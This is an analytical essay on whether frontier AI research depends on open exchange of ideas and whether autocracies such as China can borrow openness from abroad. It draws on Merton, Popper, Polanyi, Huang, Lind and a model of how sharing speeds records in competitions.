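# Does frontier AI research need open information networks, and can autocracies import what they lack?

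## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Scholars have long disagreed about whether an autocracy can produce leading technology. An autocracy is a state whose rulers face few independent checks and cannot lose power in a free election. On the traditional view, research advances when people exchange and criticise ideas without asking permission, and autocrats have good reason to stop them. In the 2020s the dispute moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It centres on China, the autocracy whose companies have come closest to building them.

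In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, the political scientist Lind (2025) writes that a decade ago most scholars thought authoritarian rule and innovation were incompatible, and many observers expected China to remain a "copycat nation". That expectation rested on what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma, in which a ruler can either keep tight control and stifle progress or allow openness and put the regime at risk. In *China Has Authoritarian Edge in AI Innovation*, the columnist Wooldridge (2023) questions the resulting belief that closed societies may copy and steal very well but will never produce real innovation without free discussion.

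At the end of 2026, Chinese models are close behind American ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. In late November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) still found OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of everyone else.

### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the belief has three premises and a conclusion:

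1. Frontier AI research requires open exchange of ideas.
2. Autocracies suppress that exchange.
3. Autocracies cannot obtain its benefits from elsewhere.
4. So autocracies cannot produce frontier AI themselves.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "open exchange" means the same thing throughout. Most people who reject the conclusion reject one of the premises, and what they expect to happen next depends heavily on which one.

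Some deny that frontier research requires open exchange. They think resources matter most, and that an autocracy can gather them as well as anyone. Zhang (2024) argues that a democracy could not replicate the approach of the United Arab Emirates, where the company G42 signed a $100 million deal with the Californian startup Cerebras for an AI supercomputer. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also gives resources a large role. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, Washington tightens chip exports and disrupts distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), and America keeps its advantage. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese firms catch up. Anthropic competes with those firms, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends, but the explanation based on resources is still a serious rival to the one based on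 openness.

Lind denies that autocracies must suppress the exchange that research needs. She argues that China's rulers practise "smart authoritarianism", keeping firm political control while opening universities and much of the private sector. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), which makes the same argument, they also let scientists and students travel and join global research networks.

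The remaining reply is that autocracies can import what they lack. Importing here means obtaining knowledge produced elsewhere by any means, including reading papers, hiring people, downloading models, training on their outputs, buying and stealing. Guo and Xu (2026), who firmly hold the traditional view, partly concede this point in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They observe that major international AI awards almost never go to breakthroughs made at Chinese institutions, but add that this might matter little if the essential breakthroughs stay open-source and researchers can still cross borders. They expect both channels to narrow, which is why they think China could fall permanently behind. Their case about research therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

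A government can borrow from abroad, open its laboratories and spend heavily at the same time, and China's arguably does. It matters which of these contributes most to its research, because cutting off imports would badly hurt a country that relies on borrowing but do much less harm to one that had built a free research culture of its own.

Autocracies might also fail at AI for reasons unrelated to ideas. The Chatham House article lists several that observers used to give, including rulers who expropriate investors and officials who plunder education budgets. Guo and Xu add weak consumer demand and deflation. Their conclusion is also about leading an industrial revolution, which is much harder than building a top model, since a country could build one and then fail to spread it through its economy. Demand affects the four-step argument only indirectly, through the revenue and user data that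 help pay for and improve the next model.

### What goes into a frontier model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers feed it huge quantities of text, code and images, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that material well. Further training rewards it for useful answers and completed tasks. This takes compute (the processing power to train, test and run the model), data, algorithms that determine how the model learns, and skilled people.

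Compute sits in physical chips and can't be sent as information. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that whoever holds a chip can generally keep others from using it. A hacker may steal some processing time, but the owner can cut off access. Governments can therefore withhold compute from a rival, as the United States does with its most advanced chips and China. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%.

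Algorithms are nearly the opposite. A company can keep an algorithm secret, but once it is published, nobody can do much to control who uses it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of RSA encryption, which the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Published data spread in the same way, but much valuable data is never published. Guo and Xu stress industrial and medical data, and records of chatbot use, which go to the company running the chatbot. Censorship may also spoil data at the source. The researcher Eddie Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship. The abstract of his study appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). An AI system identified material to censor less accurately after more censorship and repression, and adding data did not easily fix this.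 But Yang also found that the existence of the free world could improve the censor's system. His result is about a censorship tool, so it is only suggestive for general-purpose models. Still, it shows the second and third premises working in opposite directions, since repression reduces the data at home and material from abroad makes up part of the loss.

The input to AI research that is hardest to copy is what people know. Much of a good research engineer's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and is learned by working alongside others. An organisation also needs skill of its own, which economists call absorptive capacity, before it can use outside knowledge. A published algorithm is of little use to a team that cannot get it to run. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) starts from the hypothesis that the United States leads in research quality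 and creativity, while China has a larger and more motivated pool of average-quality researchers. The argument from openness is mainly about quality, since autocracies can clearly train large numbers of engineers.

A country short of chips can still import some of the results of computing done elsewhere. A model's weights may take months of computing to produce, but they are a file that can be sent across a border in an afternoon. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Even when a model's weights stay secret, distillation can pass on part of its ability.

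### Four kinds of openness

An open information network consists of people and institutions that can exchange, criticise and reuse one another's ideas without needing permission. At least four different freedoms go under that description:

- **Political speech:** people can speak, publish and organise on public matters.
- **Scientific publication:** researchers can publish their findings and read those of others.
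- **Movement of people:** researchers can change jobs, travel and work abroad.
- **Discussion inside one organisation:** colleagues can share results, admit failures and contradict their superiors.

Publication and movement make up most of what one might call research openness. A state can in principle permit this openness while censoring politics.

Whether OpenAI or the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is more "open" depends on whether the word refers to political speech or to publication. OpenAI works in a country that protects political speech but keeps its leading models proprietary, while DeepSeek works under political censorship but gives its models away. The columnist Lo emphasizes this contrast in *The paradox that is free and open technology from ‘autocratic’ China*. It also holds beyond these two companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes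 American frontier laboratories as largely proprietary and China as a major force in open-weight AI.

Freedom to travel does not always go with freedom to publish either. DeepSeek's models are freely available outside China, but since the start of 2026 the Chinese government has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, let officials bar citizens from leaving if they break technology import and export regulations.

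Movement can also shrink in a politically open country. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to a report covered by The Next Web (2026). A fall in arrivals differs from an exit ban, since scholars may stay away because of visas, pay or better offers at home, but both deprive laboratories of foreign colleagues they need.

What goes on inside an organisation is the hardest part for outsiders to see. A company that publishes nothing might still let thousands of employees argue over each other's failed experiments, while junior staff at a company that releases every model it trains might be afraid to tell the director that an idea is bad. A laboratory's publications and its country's constitution are therefore not enough to establish how freely its staff can share results and criticise ideas.

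This is a problem for the four-step argument. The claim that research requires open exchange is most convincing for discussion inside the research group, because a team that cannot criticise its own results will build on mistakes. But the claim that autocracies suppress exchange is most convincing for political speech. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that political control also affects work inside the laboratory. In GZERO Media's *How democracies nurture the growth of artificial intelligence*, the technology writer Azeem Azhar suggests that researchers begin to explore less when certain questions are forbidden, nobody is sure which, and the penalties are severe. This mechanism is plausible, but Azhar proposed it in a panel conversation, and it needs evidence from actual researchers before it can connect the two claims.

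### Helpful or necessary, leading or following

Openness is helpful if more of it produces better research when money, talent and equipment are equal. It is necessary if research of a given standard cannot happen without it, whatever else a country supplies. The conclusion that autocracies *cannot* build frontier AI follows only if openness is necessary. If it is merely helpful, an autocracy might overcome the disadvantage by spending more. Lind holds roughly this position. She says China has shown that authoritarian states can innovate, but denies that this makes them better at it than democracies.

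Writers on the subject often leave the strength of the claim vague. Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, thinks China's AI innovators "can only achieve so much" without greater political freedom, but no result could contradict this until someone specifies how much. The Daily Economy's *China's AI Paradox* makes a stronger claim, that political culture is the true contest and computing power is secondary.

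The test also needs a definition of success. A country reaches the frontier when one of its models is level with the best in the world at that moment. It leads when it is repeatedly first with new capabilities and others have to match them. It follows closely when it matches them after a short lag, measured from a capability's first appearance anywhere to the follower's version of it. A follower can improve very fast for years without reaching the frontier, because the frontier also moves. A place near the top can also be brief. The Chinese model Kimi K3 dropped several places in a global ranking within about two months of its release, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A country could also lead in several individual fields while its general-purpose models stayed behind. Gul points to ByteDance's video generator Seedance, for example, as one of the most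 capable systems of its kind.

One forecast shows why the distinction between following and leading matters. Chenggang Xu, the economist who later wrote with Guo, predicted that censorship would probably keep China's language models from getting anywhere near ChatGPT. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* compares that prediction with the arrival of DeepSeek-R1, a comparable Chinese model, in January 2025. Xu had in effect denied that China could follow closely, and he was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 does not contradict the belief Wooldridge described, which always allowed that closed societies might be first-rate followers. Xu's 2026 article with Guo reasonably retreats to a claim about leading, which a model that shows China can follow cannot test.

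| Version of the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Openness helps AI research | Researchers lose access to papers, colleagues or free discussion, keep their funds and equipment, and do equally good work |
| Openness at home is necessary for following closely | An autocracy that restricts all four kinds of openness stays only a short lag behind |
| Openness at home is necessary for reaching the frontier | Such an autocracy builds a model level with the best of its day |
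| Openness at home is necessary for leading | Such an autocracy is repeatedly first with major advances, and others copy it |
| Openness somewhere is necessary, and autocracies get by through importing | An autocracy keeps its position for years after foreign papers, people and models stop reaching it |

One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that openness is necessary. The claim that openness helps can be true despite many exceptions, so testing it requires comparisons across many researchers or countries. A country also counts as a counterexample only if it lacks the kind of openness in question. China's success is already strong evidence against the idea that a country needs free political speech to follow the frontier closely. It is much weaker evidence against a need for research openness, because China has allowed a fair amount of that.

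Either censorship or a shortage of chips could explain why China trails American firms in AI, so the American lead alone is weak evidence that frontier research needs open networks. Telling these explanations apart requires cases in which openness changed and resources did not, or the reverse.

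## The case that frontier research needs free exchange

The main arguments that frontier research requires open exchange long predate modern AI. The sociologist Robert Merton, the economist Friedrich Hayek, the philosopher Karl Popper and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi developed them between 1942 and 1962, with fascism and Soviet-style planning in mind. Together they describe three ways exchange helps research: critics find errors that an author has missed, researchers combine different people's ideas, and many people can search for a solution at once. A country or company can have one of these without the others, and each requires a different amount of freedom.

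### Finding errors

Popper argued that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". He did not think scientists were unusually fair-minded, and he held that even an honest one could not be objective without critics. In a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces, he imagines a scientist who is convinced that nobody can fault his theory. His colleagues take this as a challenge, and they are "little deterred even by authorities". Anyone with the right training can repeat the experiment and judge the result.

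In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper asked how someone could halt scientific progress. His answer, quoted in *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017), was to suppress or control laboratories, journals, conferences, universities, books, the printing press and, in the end, speech. Since a government could do all of this, he concluded that progress depends on institutions as well as curious individuals. Economists have since tested the claim statistically. But most of Popper's list concerns research and publishing, so a state that censors newspapers but leaves physics journals alone has done only a small part of what he described.

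Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that make this kind of criticism routine:

- **Universalism:** scientists judge a claim by the evidence, whoever makes it.
- **Communism:** findings belong to everyone. Merton meant common ownership of knowledge, not the political system.
- **Disinterestedness:** scientists answer to fellow experts, which limits what they can gain by cheating.
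- **Organised scepticism:** they suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence.

Merton called secrecy the antithesis of his second norm, the common ownership of scientific findings. He also thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check the results, and saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people.

This has not held up well as a description of how scientists behave. Aviles and Vertesi (2026) recount that sociologists who entered laboratories from the 1970s onwards found scientists guarding their ideas and keeping quiet about their findings. Research can evidently proceed despite a good deal of secrecy. But most scientists who hide an idea do eventually publish it and expose it to critics because, as Merton explained, recognition depends on publication. The sociologists' findings are therefore better evidence against a need for immediate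 disclosure than against a need for criticism.

In one clear case, outsiders helped correct an error in AI research. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published formulas for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text, and the formulas favoured larger models. Two years later, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that they favoured size far too heavily. The team trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on most tests. Because both groups published, every other developer could stop wasting compute in the same way. But DeepMind was also correcting its own practice, and a large closed laboratory could have run the same experiments, provided its staff were free to report that an expensive model had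 the wrong balance of size and training text.

### Combining what different people know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that good economic decisions depend on facts that no single person has and that a central planner can never fully collect. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half-empty this week, and an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities. Such facts lose most of their value when someone summarises them as statistics. Prices let people respond to these facts without knowing them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, although hardly any of them know why it is scarce.

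Hayek's argument was about knowledge of particular times and places. People often extend it to research, but he conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to command *scientific* knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose the experts. Some AI engineering does depend on local knowledge, since the people running a training job know which machines keep failing and which data look suspicious. That is a good reason for managers to leave decisions to engineers, but it has little to do with whether the engineers may criticise the government.

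Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asked how a group of helpers could finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because few of the pieces in any one person's pile would fit together. Giving everyone a full set of duplicates would be only slightly better, since the group would hardly outperform its best member. The helpers do far better if they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it has made possible.

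Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results. If they were completely isolated, each would run out of problems suggested by what everyone knew at the start, and progress would stop. A director would do almost as much harm, because they would stop acting on what they saw, and the group could be no more effective than the director alone.

The jigsaw analogy makes research look easier than it is, because everyone can see when a piece fits, whereas scientists may argue for years about a result. Polanyi dealt with this by giving a great deal of power to scientific opinion. No scientist can judge the whole of science, but each can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements produce common standards, which can be harsh. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that would have overturned much of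 atomic physics, and other physicists simply ignored them, rightly, as it turned out. Polanyi used the word "censorship" for the rejection of implausible papers. He defended scientists' freedom from officials, which still leaves them under strict control by other scientists.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is an example of recombination in AI. Google researchers published it in 2017. It relies on attention, a method of weighing different parts of a text, which researchers in Montreal had developed for machine translation. It also uses residual connections, developed at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, which make very deep networks trainable. A technique for stabilizing training came from Toronto. Nobody had planned this combination. The Beijing contribution supports Polanyi's point about published results, but it also shows that useful research can come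 from a city under authoritarian rule, in this case from a foreign company's laboratory that published its work.

### Running many searches at once

Polanyi's other argument against central direction was that nobody can tell which research will prove useful. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If even experts can't foresee such uses, it makes sense to let many scientists pursue the problems they find most promising.

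The example also shows the limits of Polanyi's argument. A large, secret and centrally directed state project built the bomb, after decades of open physics had supplied the ideas. Polanyi said he was setting aside the work of industrial and government laboratories, and frontier AI comes mostly from industrial laboratories. His claim that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill" was about academic research, so applying it to a company with a clear engineering target needs a separate argument.

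Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, is a good example of parallel search in AI. An organiser provides a dataset and a scoring rule, and anyone can submit a solution. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected 2,067 of these competitions, with about 5.8 million submissions, or roughly 2,800 each. People can search in parallel without seeing each other's solutions, so parallel search depends more on many independent attempts than on publication. Yin and Wang's model offers a way to estimate the separate gain from sharing solutions.

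### A model of how sharing affects progress

Yin and Wang imagine a long series of attempts at the same problem. They count how many of the first *n* attempts set a record by beating every earlier one.

Suppose every attempt is a fresh start that ignores earlier work, so all attempts have the same chance of being the best. The tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of beating the previous nine, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating everything before it, so new records soon become very rare. The expected number of records in *n* attempts is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*, which is roughly ln *n*, the natural logarithm of *n*.

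In this version of the model, people refine the best known solution. A solution has a huge number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. A refiner keeps everything except one component and draws a new random score for that one. If the new score is higher, the solution sets a record and the next refiner works on the next component. Otherwise, the next refiner tries the same component again.

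Most components are fairly easy to improve, but a few already score close to 1 and can stall progress for a long time. Averaged over all possible starting scores, the chance that *w* attempts in a row fail to improve a component is 1/(*w* + 1). Over a run of *n* attempts, this makes the average wait between records grow roughly as ln *n*, so the number of records grows roughly as *n*/ln *n*.

In the full model, each attempt is a fresh start with some fixed probability and a refinement otherwise. As long as some attempts are refinements, refinements eventually account for nearly all the records.

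| | Fresh starts alone (ln *n*) | With refinement (*n*/ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| One community making 1,000 attempts | About 7 records | About 145 records |
| One isolated group making 100 attempts | About 5 records | About 22 records |

Suppose ten isolated groups make 100 attempts each, so that the total is still 1,000. Each group raises its own best result about 22 times, compared with about 145 times for the single community. The ten groups' combined total of about 220 doesn't show that isolation is better, because many of those improvements would fall short of what another group had already achieved, and the groups would spend much of their time repeating each other's early improvements.

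These scaling estimates omit the constants needed to predict an actual number of records. They also depend heavily on the mix of attempts. If only one attempt in ten is a refinement, Yin and Wang's fuller formula gives about 21 records for 1,000 attempts instead of 145, again without constants.

The estimates also count records without measuring the size of each gain, which matters even more for the argument about openness. Yin and Wang assume, for simplicity, that fresh starts vary more in quality than accumulated refinements do. The big jumps in their model therefore come from fresh starts, and ten isolated groups make as many fresh starts in total as one connected community. The isolated groups lose the long series of improvements that other people could have added after each jump. If frontier AI advances mainly through refinement, sharing should be extremely valuable. If it depends on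 a few radical ideas, the model gives much less reason to think that isolation would stop progress.

Yin and Wang studied the effect of disclosure in 19 programming contests with very hard optimisation problems. In the early contests, everyone could see the leading solutions immediately. In later contests, the organisers hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. The effect is substantial but much smaller than the gap between 145 and 7, probably because contestants who couldn't see the leader's solution could still refine their own. The comparison was not randomised, and the open phase always came second within each later contest, so some of its records may have come from contestants rushing to combine ideas hidden during the first two days.

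Yin and Wang also looked at who sets records in closed data science competitions, where solutions stay hidden. The current record holder kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. They attribute this to the holder's access to the best solution. Skill could explain part of it, since a contestant good enough to set one record is more likely to set another.

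Yin and Wang expect the model to work in much the same way for frontier AI, though they have not tested this prediction on AI laboratories. Advances should accumulate faster where developers release their methods, code or weights. Otherwise, the leader can still refine its own best AI model, but everyone else must rely on rarer leaps past a model they cannot inspect.

The model only partly supports the claim that research needs open networks. It does not include political speech. In the model, what matters is access to the best solution, which people can get without general openness. For example, a laboratory in an autocracy can refine a foreign AI model once it obtains the weights.

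### From free science to free politics

Even if science needs free exchange, it does not follow that it needs democracy. Merton wrote that science is not confined to democracies and listed some of its royal patrons, including Charles II of England, Louis XIV of France and Peter the Great of Russia. He claimed instead that a democratic order gives science the best chance to achieve its full potential. That is plausible but very hard to test, because nobody knows how much French science could have achieved under a different king.

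Popper linked science and politics more closely. According to *Reflection*, an essay on an Oregon State University blog, he modelled the open society on the scientific community he had seen in Vienna and Central Europe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted citizens to examine their institutions as critically as scientists examine theories, and expected the sciences to flourish in such a society. But The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* notes that he did not equate the open society with political democracy, which he regarded as little more than a way of voting governments out. His argument supports a culture of criticism, which elections alone cannot create.

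Imperial Germany (1871–1918) is the best-known historical counterexample, because it led several fields of science without letting its people choose their rulers. Men could vote for its parliament, but the emperor appointed the chancellor, and voters could not remove the government. German science was still among the best in the world, and scientists from other countries learned German to keep up. Max Planck started quantum theory in Berlin in 1900, Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and Paul Ehrlich developed the first effective modern drug for syphilis.

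Defenders of the openness argument reply that German universities were free even though German politics was not. Professors largely chose their own research topics, published abroad and argued with colleagues across Europe. The case of Leo Arons, a physicist at the University of Berlin, shows how much scientific and political freedom could differ. In 1900 the Prussian government took away his right to teach because he belonged to the Social Democratic Party, after his faculty had refused to dismiss him. The dispute had nothing to do with his physics. Germany was also only partly an autocracy, since parliament voted on laws and budgets and the press was fairly free by the standards of the time. Its example is therefore weak evidence of what a much more repressive state could do.

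The reply is good, and it fits Polanyi's view that academic science needs to be outside the reach of politics. But anyone who accepts it gives up the claim that science needs democracy and must instead show that a modern autocracy cannot do what the German emperors did. The reply also needs independent evidence that the scientists were free, because if every success under an autocracy counts as proof of hidden freedom, no success could count against the theory. Polanyi believed that even Soviet scientific progress came from original minds choosing their own problems, but he gave no evidence for this in the essay.

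One reason an autocrat might find free universities hard to tolerate for long, Merton argued, is that scepticism spreads. Scientists used to asking for evidence may start asking about the economy or the ruling party, and people in power worry about this even when no particular discovery threatens them. German rulers had less to fear, at least from their most eminent scientists. Planck, Haber and Ehrlich were among the 93 German scientists and scholars who issued a patriotic manifesto in 1914.

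In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave an economic version of the same worry. They argued that a country with extractive institutions, which concentrate power and wealth in a narrow elite, can grow for decades by moving workers from farms to factories and adopting foreign technology. Sustained growth, however, requires innovation, which ruins established firms and creates new centres of wealth. Elites who fear losing power will eventually block it, a problem close to Huntington's king's dilemma. Acemoglu and Robinson predicted that China's growth would probably fade once the country reached middle-income living standards.

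Their theory is mainly about growth, so a strong Chinese AI model does not refute it. But an elite does not have to treat all innovation alike. A government that expects AI to strengthen its army and police has good reason to protect AI researchers, even if it holds back other industries that could threaten it.

Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan applied the argument to Chinese companies and universities in Harvard Business Review's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014). They reported that all companies with more than 50 employees had to have a Communist Party representative, and those with more than 100 needed a party cell whose leader reported to the party in the city or province. At universities, the party secretary normally outranked the president, and professors had little or no say in how the institution was run. They called the freedom to pursue ideas wherever they lead "a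 precondition for innovation in universities". In June 2012 Xi Jinping, then vice-president, toured leading universities and called for more party supervision.

This is a route by which political control could reach the laboratory, and Imperial Germany lacked it. But the article is less pessimistic than its title. Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan expected Chinese universities to be among the world's leaders in science and engineering, and noted that the government had reformed the Chinese Academy of Sciences to fund university research through peer review. They also gave an explanation unrelated to freedom, which was that Chinese firms could earn so much by adapting existing technology to a huge market that they had little reason to attempt breakthroughs. One of their examples was Alibaba, which has since become an important AI developer.

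They readily accepted that China could learn from and improve on others' work, but they doubted that it could lead. Their evidence that party control would prevent it from leading is fairly thin. They described how universities are governed but did not compare the research done under strict and relaxed party secretaries, and they acknowledged that a few secretaries had been central to their universities' success.

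## The case that autocracies can borrow openness or do without it

Since Abrami, Kirby and McFarlan wrote in 2014, the Communist Party has tightened its hold on Chinese universities and companies, and Chinese AI models have come close to the American frontier. There are three main attempts to explain how both could happen. The economist Yasheng Huang thinks China borrowed the openness it lacked, so in his view autocracies can get the benefits of open exchange from elsewhere. Lind thinks the party allowed enough openness at home, so in her view autocracies don't have to suppress the exchange that research needs. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, thinks autocracy itself gives AI companies advantages. She doesn't discuss whether researchers need free exchange, but her view implies that they can do without much of it, or that other advantages outweigh the loss.

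### Borrowing openness from abroad

Huang agrees with much of the traditional view. Ali (2023) reports a talk in which Huang divided the sources of technological progress into scale (money and trained people) and scope (inventors' freedom to follow their own ideas). He thinks Chinese governments have usually been good at scale and bad at scope.

Huang's historical evidence is a database of more than 10,000 Chinese inventions from the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century, compiled largely from the work of Joseph Needham, a British biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science. In a China Project interview about his 2023 book, *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Huang says China was most inventive before the Sui dynasty reunified it in the late sixth century, when rival states and belief systems still competed. That puts the decline about a thousand years earlier than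 most historians do. His interviewer, Kaiser Kuo, objected that constant war in those centuries might also have encouraged invention. Huang accepted the correlation but replied that war only creates demand for new technology, which somebody must still be able to supply. He planned to check whether civilian inventions follow the same pattern. Without that check, the database is fairly weak evidence that freedom was the cause.

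Huang argues that China succeeded after 1978 despite its limited scope because, although it did not have academic freedom, it "could borrow part of it by collaboration". A scientist who moves from Tsinghua University in Beijing to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gets both better training and MIT's academic freedom. The Chinese government started early, sending students to the United States before the two countries had diplomatic relations and signing scientific agreements with France before China had a law on joint ventures with foreign companies. Huang extends the point to business, citing Huawei, whose phones used Google's operating system and a German company's camera lenses.

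In an essay for Project Syndicate, he makes a similar argument about law and finance, which he says China outsourced to Hong Kong. His main example is the computer maker Lenovo, which began in 1984 under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 1988 a Hong Kong firm invested HK$900,000 (about $115,000) in a joint venture with it. Lenovo moved its legal home to Hong Kong in 1993 and listed on the stock exchange there a year later. In 2018, only three of the nine Chinese firms among the world's 20 biggest technology companies had their full legal home in mainland China. ByteDance's holding company is in Hong Kong, Alibaba's is in the Cayman Islands and Baidu's is in the British Virgin Islands.

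The Hong Kong argument is only indirectly relevant to whether research needs open exchange. Foreign courts and investors can protect a company's money, but its engineers in Beijing still work under Chinese censorship. Hong Kong helps explain how China developed rich private technology companies that could later pay for AI research. Huang's point about scientists abroad is much closer to the original dispute because it concerns the exchange of ideas.

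The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave a more general account of borrowing in his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. He argued that a late industrialiser could grow faster than the pioneers had, because it could adopt technology that others had already paid to develop. It could also find substitutes for conditions it lacked. Britain's early factory owners drew largely on private wealth. Germany had less private wealth and relied on big investment banks. Russia had little private wealth and weak banks, so it relied on the state, which taxed the peasants heavily.

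Huang would accept the backlog but is much more sceptical about substitutes. Gerschenkron's substitutes were domestic, and many admirers of China's economy think its state banks and industrial policy worked in the same way. Huang denies that China found any such "third way". He thinks its entrepreneurs succeeded because the government let them use ordinary market institutions elsewhere.

Gerschenkron's argument also explains catching up better than it explains overtaking. A country six months behind can choose from only six months of other people's methods, rather than the 20 years' worth available to a country 20 years behind, though the leaders keep adding more. Huang suspects that leading and following suit different people: "Rebels create, conformists replicate." Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb in America had left-wing sympathies, and he bets that those who repeated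 the work in the Soviet Union and China were loyal communists, which made them conformists in their own countries.

Huang argues that openness is still necessary, but that a country can rely on openness abroad as long as it has access to it. China should therefore run into trouble if it loses that access. He expects innovation there to continue, but to cost more and cover a narrower range, since a country working alone has to supply every part of the research system itself.

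In August 2023 he wrote that China would soon feel the loss of Hong Kong's legal autonomy, which the National Security Law of 2020 had largely destroyed. The results so far are mixed. DeepSeek released R1 less than a year and a half later using money from its founder's Chinese hedge fund, and did not need investors in Hong Kong. But in January 2026 two other Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so the territory's capital market has survived the loss of much of its legal independence.

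Neither case tests his claim about research, because Chinese laboratories could still read foreign papers and download foreign models. The decline in scientific collaboration is a closer test. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, papers with both American and Chinese authors have fallen by some 20% in recent years, while China has become a global leader in science. This seems to count against Huang's claim, but a 20% fall is far from a complete break, and the damage might take years to appear. Kuo suggested to him that China had perhaps been open long enough to "run on fumes" for a while. Huang replied that he couldn't see how this would work in semiconductors, a highly collaborative industry.

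### Allowing some openness at home

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington described the king's dilemma faced by modernising monarchs such as the Shah of Iran and Haile Selassie of Ethiopia. A king who wanted reform had to centralise power to overcome the old elite. But reform produced students, officials and professionals who wanted some of that power, and a king who had just centralised it found it very hard to share. Both monarchs were overthrown in the 1970s.

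Lind's version of the dilemma concerns innovation instead of reform. Innovation requires educated people and foreign contacts, which also make it easier to organise an opposition. Under the smart authoritarianism she describes in *Autocracy 2.0*, governments try to separate the freedoms that researchers and businesses use from those that help people act together against the government.

*China's Smart Authoritarianism*, Lind's essay in Foreign Affairs, describes how the Chinese Communist Party let private companies, commercial media and non-profit organisations grow but shut down those that strayed into politics. In 2009, for example, the authorities closed Gongmeng, a legal advocacy group that had published research on the protests in Tibet, on questionable charges of tax evasion. Police detain known activists shortly before sensitive anniversaries, which attracts much less attention than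 breaking up a protest. Censors often slow foreign websites instead of blocking them. This probably does little harm to research, since a chemist who needs a foreign paper will put up with a slow connection, while someone idly curious about the Tiananmen Square massacre may give up.

Lind doesn't think this arrangement maximises growth. She told Hendrix in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China* (2026) that Xi Jinping knows some of his policies harm the economy and accepts that harm in exchange for control. She also sets a fairly low bar for success, since China needs only to be good enough to compete militarily and economically. *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, Bequelin's (2026) review of her book, notes that she counts small improvements in production and distribution as innovation, and quotes her view that China "may never overtake the United States". Her evidence from batteries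 and electric cars therefore shows that an autocracy can reach the frontier in some industries, but it doesn't settle whether one can lead in AI.

Bequelin also doubts that smart authoritarianism deserves so much credit for China's rise. China began exporting cheap goods just as world trade was expanding, and it had a huge domestic market and a large entrepreneurial diaspora. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore modernised in similar ways under very different political systems. If those advantages explain most of China's rise, smart authoritarianism may have done little more than not obstruct it.

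A more serious objection for AI is that the arrangement depends on the ruler's restraint. The abstract of Lind's earlier MIT talk, *Authoritarians at the Cutting Edge*, lists "constrain leaders" among the things smart authoritarian regimes do. Xi has removed several of those constraints. He abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. In *Can Chinese Authoritarianism Stay Smart?*, Lind (2025) recalls that after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government in a speech, the authorities cancelled the $37 billion stock market flotation of its affiliate Ant Group.

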